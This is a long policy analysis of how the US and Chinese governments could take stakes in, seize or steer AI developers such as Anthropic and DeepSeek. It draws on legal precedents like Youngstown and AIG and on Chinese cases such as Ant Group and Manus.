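The political damage could be greater. On 2 July 2026 Trump boasted about the Intel stake: "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months". Even at the June peak, the gain was about $52 billion. A president who presents a rising share price as a personal success has a reason to avoid orders that would lower it.

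The government's treatment of Nvidia gives some idea of the danger. In August 2025, four months after restricting sales of the H20 chip to China on security grounds, officials allowed them in return for 15% of the revenue. The deal gave the government no stake in Nvidia, and trade talks with China and Nvidia's lobbying may have mattered more than the money. Still, the government now earned more if it approved more exports.

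Huddleston and DeHaven also worry that officials might buy from companies the government partly owns and treat them leniently, which would make it harder for newcomers to compete. Officials might also use the stake to influence what a chatbot tells its users. David Sacks similarly warned that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". Huddleston and DeHaven also doubt that a company can freely agree to give up shares when it depends on the government for contracts and permits, and Intel's minutes support this doubt.

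Foreign customers might object too. Intel earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States and warned investors that the U.S. government's large stake could expose it to foreign subsidy laws and other restrictions. A chatbot company asks customers for much more sensitive information than a chipmaker, so a foreign bank or ministry might worry more about who owns it.

Kalash proposes to limit these dangers by placing the shares in a public fund separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund would have few or no votes, and it would appoint either no directors or independent ones who looked after only its financial interests. Partly state-owned companies would get no exemption from competition or liability law. These rules would reduce political interference, but they would also remove most of the influence and information that officials might want from the shares. The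 government would be left with a financial investment, and it would still have a reason to care about the share price.

### Research on partly state-owned companies

Most research on state shareholding measures its effect on profits. In *Ownership and Performance in Competitive Environments* (1989), Anthony Boardman and Aidan Vining compared the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States in 1983, controlling for factors such as size, industry and country. Companies with mixed public and private ownership were less profitable and less efficient than private ones. They did no better than fully state-owned companies, and worse on some measures, perhaps because public and private owners wanted different things. But the study covers a single year, and governments often buy into companies that are already in trouble.

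*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (2015), by Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson, covers a situation closer to the plans for AI. It compares about a thousand purchases of listed shares by state investment funds with similar purchases by private investors. Share prices rose when a state fund bought in, but by less than when a private investor did. Over the next three years, sales growth and return on assets declined at the companies the state funds had invested in. The price gap was wider when the fund took a board seat, which supports Kalash's advice to avoid board seats.

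*Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder* (2013), by Carlos Inoue, Sergio Lazzarini and Aldo Musacchio, examined listed Brazilian companies in which the national development bank held minority stakes. The stakes were associated with a higher return on assets, and with more investment by companies that had good projects but little access to money. These benefits shrank as Brazil's financial institutions improved. Intel in 2025 somewhat resembled the companies with little access to money, because it needed cash for its factories, but Anthropic does not resemble them much, because it has the cash from its IPO.

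*Government Ownership and Corporate Governance* (2012), a study of companies in the European Union by Ginka Borisova and colleagues, found that state ownership was associated overall with weaker corporate governance, which includes board independence and shareholder rights. In countries with English-style common law, it was associated with better governance. Golden shares were especially harmful, but this is partly true by definition, because giving one shareholder a veto takes rights away from the others.

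R Street relies on individual cases instead, and its example of Deutsche Telekom is unconvincing. It blames Germany's slow broadband on the state's remaining stake in the company, and contrasts Germany with Scandinavia, where progress was rapid. But Norway's government owned more than half of the telephone company Telenor, and Sweden's owned over a third of the telephone company Telia, so state shareholding alone cannot explain why Germany fell behind them.

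These studies measure what a stake may cost the company, but not whether the government gets what it wants. Keeping the Granite City plant open may lower US Steel's profits, which would appear as a failure in a study of returns, but the White House considers it a success. A government that wanted an AI developer to delay a dangerous model would also accept lower profits. But a 5% stake would give it too few votes to force the delay, which it could get instead through an export order or a new law.

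## Could a government seize an AI company, and at what price?

The founders and the trust would still control Anthropic if a government held 5% of its stock, or even half. If they refused to give up control, the government could try to seize it. Under American law, the government would need legal authority to seize the property and would have to pay for it.

The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Courts interpret public use broadly, so national defence would easily qualify. Porcaro points out that the government can take almost any kind of property, including patents, copyrights and company shares. Owners can dispute the price or argue that officials lacked the authority, but they can't simply refuse to sell.

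### Could the president act alone?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to go on strike. President Truman feared the army would run short of weapons, so a few hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay and run the mills for the government.

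The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. In the main opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from the Constitution or from Congress, and that Truman's order had no basis in either. Two laws allowed seizures under certain conditions, but Truman had not used them. The government called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act (DPA), "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Black added that Congress could authorise a seizure.

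A president who wanted to seize an AI developer would have even less law to rely on. The seizure power in the DPA lapsed in 1953. A 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but it would be hard to apply to a company's voting shares. Officials would probably need a new law. Some of the justices who ruled against Truman thought a president might be able to act alone in a more extreme emergency, so government lawyers could argue that a sufficiently dangerous AI model created one.

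Even if the company won in court, the ruling might come too late to protect its model weights. The government held the steel mills for nearly eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, and then returned them. If officials held an AI company for that long, they could copy the weights. A judge could order them to delete the copies but would struggle to check that they had.

### How control could cost less than the company

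Porcaro imagines a company with 100 million identical shares worth $2 each. The government could take all of them for $200 million. It could also take 51%, enough to choose the directors, for $102 million. The remaining shareholders might sue, but they would have a weak case if the government went on running the business much as before.

The trust's Class T share and the founders' Class F share carry control of Anthropic but no claim on its profits. Porcaro asks what would happen if the government took only those two shares. When he wrote in November 2026, Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, nearly a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year.

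| What the government takes | Cost in Porcaro's example | Cost at Anthropic's target valuation | Would it control Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every share | $200 million | About $1.4 trillion | Yes |
| 51% of the shares with a claim on profits | $102 million | $714 billion | No, because the founders and the trust could still outvote it |
| Only the shares that carry control | Not applicable | Unknown | Yes, if the shares kept their powers |

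Porcaro thinks the price of the two shares could be far below $1.4 trillion, but doubts it would be zero, since control of Anthropic is worth something. The government might need only the Class T share, which would let it elect a majority of the board. The board could then dismiss the chief executive, although the founders would still win most shareholder votes.

### What is a share worth if nobody can sell it?

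Courts usually set compensation at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. For an ordinary listed share, they can look up the price on the stock exchange. Nobody trades Anthropic's two control shares, so a judge would have to estimate their value some other way.

The trust would have trouble showing that it had lost any money. Its share pays no dividends, and Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". Compensation depends on what the owner loses, even if the government gains much more. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that a state owed nothing for taking the interest on small sums that lawyers held for their clients, because the clients could not have earned any interest themselves after costs. The government could make the same argument about the Class T share.

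The founders have a better claim. Buyers commonly pay 20% to 40% more than the market price to take over a listed company, partly because they get to run it. The two shares would cost $420 billion if a court valued control of Anthropic at 30% of the company, or $14 billion at 1%. The higher figure is probably too high, because someone who bought only these shares would receive none of the profits from running Anthropic better. Courts also ignore any extra value that property has only because the government needs it.

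Courts sometimes compensate owners for things that have no ordinary market. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years. The Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the owner deserved payment for the temporary loss of its customers as well as rent for the building. But the laundry had been earning money from those customers, whereas the founders earn nothing directly from the Class F share.

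It would also be hard to value Anthropic from its past profits. When the government ran the railways during the First World War, it paid the owners their average operating income from the previous three years. Rijo reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. A payment based on such results would be tiny compared with a share price that reflects hopes of enormous profits. The official summary of the Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* says that the damage from seizing a working business may be impossible to measure.

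### Could the other shareholders claim compensation?

If the government took the two control shares and Anthropic's stock fell by half, the public shareholders would lose about $700 billion but still own all their shares.

Porcaro thinks Anthropic's investors might have a surprisingly weak claim. They bought into a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its public purpose ahead of profit, and Anthropic had warned them that the trust might act against their financial interests. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's further warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The government could argue that these investors had no control to lose.

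An older case also supports the government. In 1918 it requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the year, which ruined a customer's contract to buy some of that steel cheaply. The Supreme Court refused to compensate the customer in 1923, because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. Anthropic's investors would similarly be complaining about how the seizure of someone else's property affected them.

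But the investors had agreed to let the trust weigh their interests against humanity's, not to let the Pentagon run the company. They would have a stronger claim if the government shut Anthropic down or turned it entirely over to military work. A court would then consider how much value they had lost, what they could reasonably have expected when they invested, and how far the government had interfered with their property.

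The founders might also be able to claim compensation for a fall in the value of their ordinary shares. When the government takes part of a piece of land, it must usually pay for the damage to the rest. The seven founders own about 9% of Anthropic, worth some $126 billion at the target valuation, so a 50% fall would cost them $63 billion. A court might reject the comparison with land because the Class F share belongs to the founders' joint company and not to them personally. If the court accepted the comparison, the seizure would cost the government much more.

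### Would the control shares still work after a seizure?

Supervoting shares often lose their extra votes when they change hands. At Meta, a founder share with ten votes generally becomes an ordinary share with one vote when someone outside a short list of permitted holders acquires it. If that rule applied to a seizure, a government that took Mark Zuckerberg's entire 13% stake would get only about 13% of the votes.

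At Anthropic, a seizure could cause the Class F share to disappear, because the share depends on at least three founders staying in their joint company. If the government seized the founders' interests in the joint company, none of them would remain and the share would lapse about three months later. Ordinary shareholders would then decide the general vote. If the government instead took the share and left the founders in their joint company, the founders might argue that the share's powers were meant only for them. A share that might soon lapse would cost the government less in compensation but would also be less useful.

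The Class T share would not lapse in this way. The trust's agreement would bind the trustees, but not a government that took the share from them.

The government could try to remove any remaining obstacles by amending the charter. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the charter, explains that changing the trust's powers required a large majority of shareholders and at least 75% of the board, or six directors on a board of seven. The Class T share elects only four, so under that rule the government would also have needed the Class F share or some cooperative directors. Since the IPO, employees' Class E shares also carry votes on certain governance protections, which could give the staff a way to resist.

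Ordinary restrictions on selling shares would probably matter less. Before the IPO, Anthropic's bylaws made any transfer void unless the board had approved it, according to Anthropic (2026), but a private rule like this can't usually block a lawful seizure. Congress could also pass a law that let the control shares keep their powers once the government held them. But if Congress were willing to do that, it could instead give officials the specific powers they wanted over AI companies.

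### How the government got nearly 80% of AIG

The closest modern precedent is the rescue of the American insurer AIG in September 2008. AIG had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage-related debt, and when the housing market collapsed, those firms demanded cash. On Friday 12 September, AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion, and by the end of the weekend it needed more than $75 billion.

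According to the Federal Circuit's *Starr International Company v. United States* (2017), the Federal Reserve offered AIG an $85 billion loan in return for 79.9% of the company. The treasury secretary also required AIG to replace its chief executive. All but one of AIG's directors thought the terms were better than bankruptcy, and the board accepted. The government paid $500,000 for its stake, in addition to promising the loan.

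AIG stayed on the stock exchange and repaid the loan, with about $6.7 billion in interest and fees. The government sold its shares by December 2012 for a gain of at least $17.6 billion.

Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued for more than $20 billion on behalf of itself and other investors. More than 274,000 shareholders joined. WLF (2017), a legal group that supported them, complained that many other financial companies had borrowed from the Federal Reserve during the crisis but only AIG had to hand over most of its equity.

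In 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand shares in return for its loan to AIG. But he awarded the shareholders nothing, because without the loan their shares would have been worthless. Both sides appealed. In 2017 the appeals court threw out the finding of illegality without deciding whether it was correct. It held that the right to sue belonged to AIG, which had issued the new shares, and AIG's board had already declined to sue. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in March 2018, as SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States* records.

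Starr had argued that the deal was no different from taking four of every five shares from each investor. The appeals court disagreed, because new shares dilute all the existing ones equally, whereas a transfer takes property from a particular owner. Under that reasoning, Anthropic's founders and trust could sue in their own right if the government took their shares. Public shareholders would have a harder time, because much of their complaint would be that the government had harmed Anthropic. The right to sue over that harm would ordinarily belong to Anthropic, and the government would by then be choosing the company's directors.

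Investors might do better if they challenged what the government did after it took control. In 2009, when AIG's share price was close to the New York Stock Exchange's $1 minimum, its shareholders approved a plan to merge every 20 shares into one. The plan also left enough unissued shares for the government to turn its special stock into ordinary stock. Starr called the plan a trick to get around a separate vote in which shareholders had refused to authorise more shares. The Federal Circuit let investors sue because the government already controlled AIG. They lost because the plan's main purpose had been to keep the company listed.

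AIG's board agreed to the deal because it needed money within a day. Anthropic had $131 billion even before its IPO, so the government would have to threaten it with something other than bankruptcy, such as a long export ban. If Anthropic then agreed to issue a new control share to the government, public investors would face the same difficulty Starr faced. A deal made under pressure could therefore be legally safer for officials than an open seizure, if the founders and the trust's directors gave in.

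### What the government would still lack

If the government took control of Anthropic, it would get the current model weights, the research records and the power to replace managers, but it could not make the engineers stay. California, where Anthropic is based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so they could leave for Google or Meta. Many also own company stock and would lose money if the seizure lowered its price. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI suggests many would be willing to leave together.

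The government could run the existing models with a much smaller staff. But a leading model stays ahead for only a few months, so without the people who build new ones the company would soon be worth much less. This may change as AI does more of the research. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI. If the plan succeeds, a government that seized Anthropic would depend less on researchers who might resign, but it would still need people it trusted to check the AI's work.

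Anthropic also rents most of its computing power. Besides its long-term commitments, it spent about $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, or 29% of that quarter's revenue, according to Rijo. Long-term contracts would normally stay in force if the company changed owners, unless they let the supplier leave, but short-term suppliers could decline to renew. Officials could use Defense Production Act orders to reserve capacity in the United States, but they would have to pay for it.

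The US government would take on Anthropic's bills along with the company. If half its customers left because they didn't want a chatbot run by the government, Anthropic would lose about $34 billion a year in revenue at its third-quarter rate. The government would have to cover the gap or let the company shrink, so buying two cheap shares could commit taxpayers to funding a very expensive business.

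Foreign facilities would be harder still to secure. As Anthropic's controlling shareholder, the government could instruct the company's foreign subsidiaries, but local authorities could stop them from obeying. Britain, for example, could probably review the change of control under its 2021 law on sensitive industries. A host government could also shut down machines on its territory when Washington wanted to use them.

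### The case for public ownership

Schneier and Sanders would avoid most of the cost of a seizure by waiting for the companies to fail. They argued in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic might never make a lasting profit, because their models are expensive to train and soon out of date, customers are learning to use them more sparingly, and competitors give away models that are only a few months behind. If investors lost faith, the government could take over the companies and turn them into public agencies.

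Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. Research would go to institutions like the national laboratories, supervised by Congress. The data centres would work more like electricity or water utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. The public could then decide what the models were for, the laboratories could share results instead of repeating one another's expensive training runs, and no advertiser could pay to have a chatbot promote its products. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

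The timing of a seizure matters because compensation depends on the company's value at the time. Shareholders of a bankrupt AI company might be owed nothing, like AIG's investors. But Anthropic's IPO in November showed that the failure Schneier and Sanders describe was not imminent. Anthropic lost money in the third quarter, and it is still unclear whether it will be profitable in the long run.

They also underestimate how hard it would be to keep the staff. They praise the companies' remarkably talented scientists but would pay them civil-service salaries, and say anyone dissatisfied can leave. Many of the scientists would have better offers unless every private laboratory had collapsed too. Some readers of Schneier's blog objected to the plan because they didn't trust the current administration with the technology, and others because they expected private companies to buy anything worth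 keeping.

*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) proposes seizing the companies and giving their owners "$20 and bus fare". The Fifth Amendment rules this out while the companies are worth more than a trillion dollars. The closest alternative a court might accept is Porcaro's plan, which would let investors keep their shares and pay only for control.

### Why officials may never need to seize a company

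Formal nationalization would be slow, and officials already have other ways to get much of what they might want from it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that the government could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make companies accept defence contracts and to control who gets computing power. If it reserved enough chips for its own project, nobody else could train a leading model. This would resemble nationalization without changing who owns the companies, though she notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows it without approval from Congress or the courts.

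A takeover might also make AI more dangerous. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US government project that races to build advanced AI with private development under light regulation. They expect less misuse under the government project, because fewer people would have access to the models. But they think it would make war and lasting authoritarian rule more likely, and they consider the risk of losing control of the AI equally high in both cases. These ratings are their own judgement and apply to a project racing for global dominance. A government that seized a company to stop its research would run different risks.

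The R Street Institute opposes state control more generally and points out that every major technological revolution has led to calls for it. That pattern is weak evidence against the present calls, because the US government took ownership of nuclear technology and kept bomb-making out of private hands.

As of early December 2026, the administration had shown no sign of preparing a seizure. Its export order in June had stopped sales of Anthropic's best models without a vote in Congress or any compensation. A seizure would make more sense if the government needed long-term work from a company whose leaders would neither agree nor step aside. Officials would then have to run the company with whichever engineers stayed.

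## How does China direct its private AI companies?

Chinese officials have more legal ways to control a private company than American officials do, and the company has little chance of defeating them in court. The state seldom needs to own much of a company to control it. Founders, private investors and technology companies own most of the leading Chinese AI developers, although state investment in one of them is growing.

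### Who owns the Chinese developers

Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to Griessel's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (2026). DeepSeek took no large outside investment until 2026. Liang kept control by leading the first round himself, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026).

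A second round in October raised 105.5 billion yuan, about $15.8 billion, from nearly 30 investors. The technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL contributed the most. State investors supplied 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information. The state investors included the national AI fund, two telephone companies and the insurer China Life.

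State investors supplied about 19% of the two rounds combined, which implies that the first round raised about 50 billion yuan. The state's contribution therefore grew from about 1 billion yuan to more than 28 billion. State investors own much less than 27% of the company, because that figure is their share of the money raised in October. If the October round sold a tenth of DeepSeek, they received 2.7% of the company.

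Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both had depended on venture capital, and American limits on investment in Chinese AI had made it scarcer, as The Information noted shortly before they listed. Moonshot is still private. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reported in 2024 that it owned about 36% of Moonshot, though later funding rounds have probably reduced that share.

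| Developer | Main known owners | State and foreign money | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang and his hedge fund, Tencent, CATL | State investors supplied about 19% of the money raised in 2026 | Liang |
| Moonshot | Founders, Alibaba, Tencent and venture funds | American investment reportedly needs Beijing's approval | Mainly its founders |
| Alibaba | Public investors | Many foreign shareholders, and a state-backed fund with 1% of a subsidiary | A partnership of senior managers, which nominates most directors |
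| Zhipu | Founders, venture funds, Chinese technology companies | Several local-government funds, and a Saudi Aramco venture fund | Founders who vote together |
| MiniMax | Founder, Alibaba, the game company miHoYo | Abu Dhabi's main investment authority bought shares in the IPO | The founder, through supervoting shares |

### What a 1% share can do

A special management share is the Chinese version of a golden share. A fund linked to a regulator buys about 1% of a company's Chinese subsidiary, usually one that holds an important licence. The purchase agreement gives the fund a seat on the subsidiary's board, and sometimes a veto.

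In April 2021 a company linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. It paid 2 million yuan (about $300,000), a token price given that ByteDance as a whole was worth more than $100 billion. A similar stake in a subsidiary of Weibo, a social network, came with a veto over certain content decisions. In January 2023 a state-backed fund bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary.

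The regulator could already order these companies to remove content. The board seat lets an official hear about a planned decision and object before the company makes it. But the best-documented stakes are in media and social platforms, so they are weak evidence of how officials would use a stake to influence how a company trains an AI model.

Party committees give officials another way to influence private companies. Communist Party rules call for a branch in any company with at least three party members, and the law requires the company to let it operate. At a private company, the committee usually has no formal vote on business decisions. In *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021), Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt examined listed companies' charters from 2015 to 2018 and found that most state-controlled companies had written in a role for the party, but few private ones had.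 A committee can still pass on officials' wishes and report problems, and researchers can't measure that influence from a charter.

### Permission to launch, list and leave

Since August 2023, a developer has had to register a chatbot with the internet regulator before offering it to the Chinese public. The developer first tests the model's answers. Under the technical standard, the model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, many of them political, and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. The developer then submits the results and may have to make changes. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

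Registration is compulsory, unlike early access in the United States, but it applies only to services offered to the public in China. A company can train a model for research, or sell one only abroad, without registering it.

Beijing is now tightening control over foreign sales too. In July 2026 officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known internationally as Z.ai) about limiting foreign access to the best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. The controls would cover transferring a model or installing it on foreign servers, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The American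 order on Fable 5, by contrast, restricted online use.

China's approach protects companies' online sales while giving officials a say before a developer publishes a model's weights. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and foreign licensing by 22 October, so the government has not used these rules to end open publication.

Officials can also decide how a company raises money. Chinese companies must register a foreign or Hong Kong listing with the securities regulator, which has recently discouraged listings through an offshore parent, known as red-chip listings. According to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), only one red-chip company reportedly obtained clearance for Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 20 in a similar period of 2025. Some companies had to dismantle their offshore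 structures first.

The rules also cover employees. Since June 2026, officials have been able to review arrangements that send technical experts abroad or train foreigners, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. American officials can usually restrict what an engineer shares with foreigners, but they can't easily stop the engineer from traveling abroad.

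### Foreign investors with profits but little control

China limits or bans foreign ownership in parts of its internet industry. Since about 2000, many companies have avoided these limits through a variable interest entity (VIE), which uses contracts in place of shares.

The founders create a parent company, often in the Cayman Islands, and foreigners buy its shares. The parent sets up a subsidiary in China. Chinese citizens, usually including a founder, own a separate company that holds the restricted licences. This company signs contracts that pass most of its profits to the subsidiary, and its owners promise to vote as the subsidiary instructs.

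Suppose the licensed company earns 100 million yuan before paying the subsidiary, and the contracts require a service fee of 95 million. The subsidiary can send the fee, after tax, to the Cayman parent as a dividend. Foreign shareholders have a claim on most of the profit, but they own no shares in the company that holds the licences. If the licensed company's Chinese owners break the contracts, the foreign shareholders may have to ask a Chinese court to enforce an arrangement designed to get around China's limits on foreign ownership.

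In 2010 and 2011 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, moved its payment business, Alipay, to a Chinese company he controlled. He said that foreign ownership was an obstacle to getting a licence Alipay needed. Alibaba's largest shareholders, Yahoo and the Japanese group SoftBank, objected but did not get Alipay back, and settled for a share of its future value.

Zhipu uses a simpler structure. It is a Chinese company, and foreigners can buy its Hong Kong shares directly. The securities regulator prefers this form. It gives investors a firmer claim to the business, but the company has no offshore parent beyond the reach of Chinese law.

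### How officials stopped Ant Group's IPO

Alipay grew into Ant Group, which also arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. In late 2020, Ant was about to raise at least $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, at a price that valued the company at about $313 billion. The IPO would have been the largest up to that time.

On 24 October 2020 Ma told a conference in Shanghai that China's banks had a "pawnshop" mentality and that the country's financial regulation was outdated. Four regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives on 2 November. The same day, officials published draft rules requiring online lenders to supply at least 30% of the money for loans they made jointly with banks. The Shanghai exchange suspended the IPO on 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, and Ant also stopped the Hong Kong listing.

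Regulators had reason to worry about Ant's lending. Ant had arranged about 2.15 trillion yuan of outstanding credit, but only about 2% was on its own books. If the 30% rule had applied to all of it, Ant would have needed to fund about 645 billion yuan instead of 43 billion. But lending was probably not the only reason for stopping the IPO, because officials had approved it weeks before. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping personally decided to stop it after Ma's speech.

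Neither Ant's shareholders nor Ma, who controlled more than half of its votes, could protect the company. The shareholders included China's national pension fund and Singapore's GIC and Temasek, both of which have since invested in Anthropic. Officials ordered a restructuring, and in January 2023 Ant announced changes that cut Ma's votes to about 6%. That July, the authorities fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.12 billion yuan. Ant then offered to buy back shares at a price that valued it at about $79 billion, three-quarters less than in the planned IPO.

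A state-owned company from Hangzhou, Ant's home city, later bought 10% of Ant's consumer-lending business. But the state had already stopped Ant's IPO and forced it to restructure without this stake.

### How China reversed Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that can plan and carry out tasks, such as research, with little human help. Engineers in Beijing developed an early version. A Singapore company later took over the business, and in 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment. Manus then moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and closed its operations in China. On 29 December 2025, it announced that Meta was buying it. Press reports put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

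Meta, an American company, was therefore buying Manus, a Singaporean one, but China's commerce ministry still announced a review on 8 January 2026. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported that on 27 April the office that reviews foreign investment prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to cancel it, in a one-line statement that did not name Meta. The purchase was the first foreign acquisition that China had publicly blocked under rules in force since 2021.

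Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* explains how Chinese law could apply to Manus's sale to Meta. The law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in China. Officials described the deal as a purchase of the "Manus project", which let them look beyond the Singapore company to the Chinese engineers and research behind it. The decision is final, so neither Meta nor Manus could appeal. An American developer can ask a judge to overturn a government order, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon blacklisted it.

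The official reasons remain unclear. Withers links the decision to restrictions on exporting technology and data, but Chambers points out that officials listed those laws as subjects to examine and never announced that anyone had broken them. In *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a Beijing lawyer suggests that officials also wanted to keep a strategically important business from coming under American control.

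Beijing had to enforce the order outside China. 信報's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, citing the Financial Times, reported in August that China planned to lift a travel ban on Manus's founders and that the company's chief executive, Xiao Hong, expected to return to Singapore. China's foreign ministry had earlier said it was unaware of such a ban. A ban would have given officials leverage over the people Meta most wanted to employ. Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, which gave it another reason to comply.

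By June, Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). Tencent, ZhenFund, HongShan and other former shareholders reportedly bought Manus back for $2 billion. Manus became independent again on 1 September with its founders in charge, according to 财新's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Tencent was due to become the largest shareholder but would not control the company.

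The buyers got a good price. Manus's annual revenue had risen from about $100 million when Meta bought it to as much as $500 million, so the price fell from 20 times revenue to about four. 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026) adds that Meta's advertising system had helped the growth, which might slow after the separation. Investors were confident enough to put in more than $500 million by October. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) cites a source saying the company would not start preparing a Hong Kong listing before 2027.

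In this case, the Chinese state changed who owned a company without buying it. Private investors paid for the reversal.

### What research finds about state shares

Studies disagree about whether a state shareholder helps or harms a Chinese company, partly because the connections to officials that protect a company also let those officials interfere in it.

*Profiting from Government Stakes in a Command Economy* (2010), by Charles Calomiris, Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang, measured the protection that state ownership gives companies. In 2001 China unexpectedly announced that it would sell some of its shares in listed companies, and the next year it cancelled the plan. Share prices of companies with larger state stakes did worse after the announcement and better after the cancellation, so investors apparently valued the political connections. Investors may also have feared that the extra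 supply of shares would lower prices, which could explain part of this pattern.

*The Rise of State-Connected Private Owners in China* (2020), by Chong-En Bai and colleagues, used registration records for all Chinese companies to track private owners who invested alongside the state, directly or through a partner. Their share of registered capital rose by almost 20 percentage points between 2000 and 2019. The researchers estimate that these connections may have added 4.2% a year to private-sector output. The estimate depends on their economic model, and officials may have picked partners who would have grown quickly anyway.

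Companies can perform worse when officials help run them. Joseph Fan, T. J. Wong and Tianyu Zhang studied 790 newly listed companies that the state had partly privatised. About 27% had a chief executive who was a current or former official, and over three years their shares returned almost 18% less than those of the others. The officials may not have caused the whole gap, because the state may have put them in charge of companies with poorer prospects.

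*Investing with the Government* (2024), an experiment by Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu, provides the most direct evidence on whether private investors want the state as a partner. The researchers asked Chinese venture-capital and private-equity managers to rate imaginary investors with randomly assigned characteristics. They used the answers to match the managers with real investors, which gave the managers a reason to answer honestly. On average, private managers disliked investors with government ties, mainly because of interference, and the best-performing managers disliked them most. DeepSeek nonetheless accepted much more state money in October 2026 than in its first round, possibly because it was seeking enormous sums and a Chinese developer may find it risky to refuse the state.

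None of these studies isolates the effect of a 1% special management share, and none covers companies whose main product is an AI model.

### Can Beijing steer too much?

The Cairo Review argues that China has little need to nationalize AI developers because it can already steer them. Besides issuing rules, the state can buy a company's products, give it access to publicly funded computing power, or bring it into a project with state-owned companies. These measures leave managers free to compete for customers and staff. The magazine calls this a "strategic exoskeleton" around private companies.

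It predicts that Beijing would consider harsher measures if an indispensable developer resisted guidance, a model caused a serious incident, or war seemed likely. Beijing might also do so after an American breakthrough, or if a developer relied on foreign computers or capital that officials could not control. Even then, it would probably impose stricter licences and compulsory access before seizing a company.

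The Ant and Manus cases support this argument, since officials got what they wanted from both companies without taking them over. But in both cases officials were stopping a transaction. The magazine finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in military work, so there is little public evidence of whether China can direct such work.

The main objection to steering is that it drives away the people and money that make private companies useful. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that the number of new Chinese start-ups had fallen from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023, based on data from the research company IT Juzi. The treatment of Ant can explain only part of this decline, because the count probably misses many recent start-ups that IT Juzi had not yet found, and because the pandemic, a property slump and American investment limits also contributed.

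The fundraising by DeepSeek and Manus in 2026 is evidence that state steering has not deterred domestic investors, but both governments now restrict American investment. Kot (2025) argues in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* that Beijing's power over private companies also makes it harder for foreigners to tell civilian technology from military technology. Washington responded by replacing controls on particular military users with wider restrictions on China. Kot's evidence comes from one country's policy, but it suggests that a Chinese developer can lose access to foreign chips because of what its government could order it to do, even if its owners have no interest in military work.

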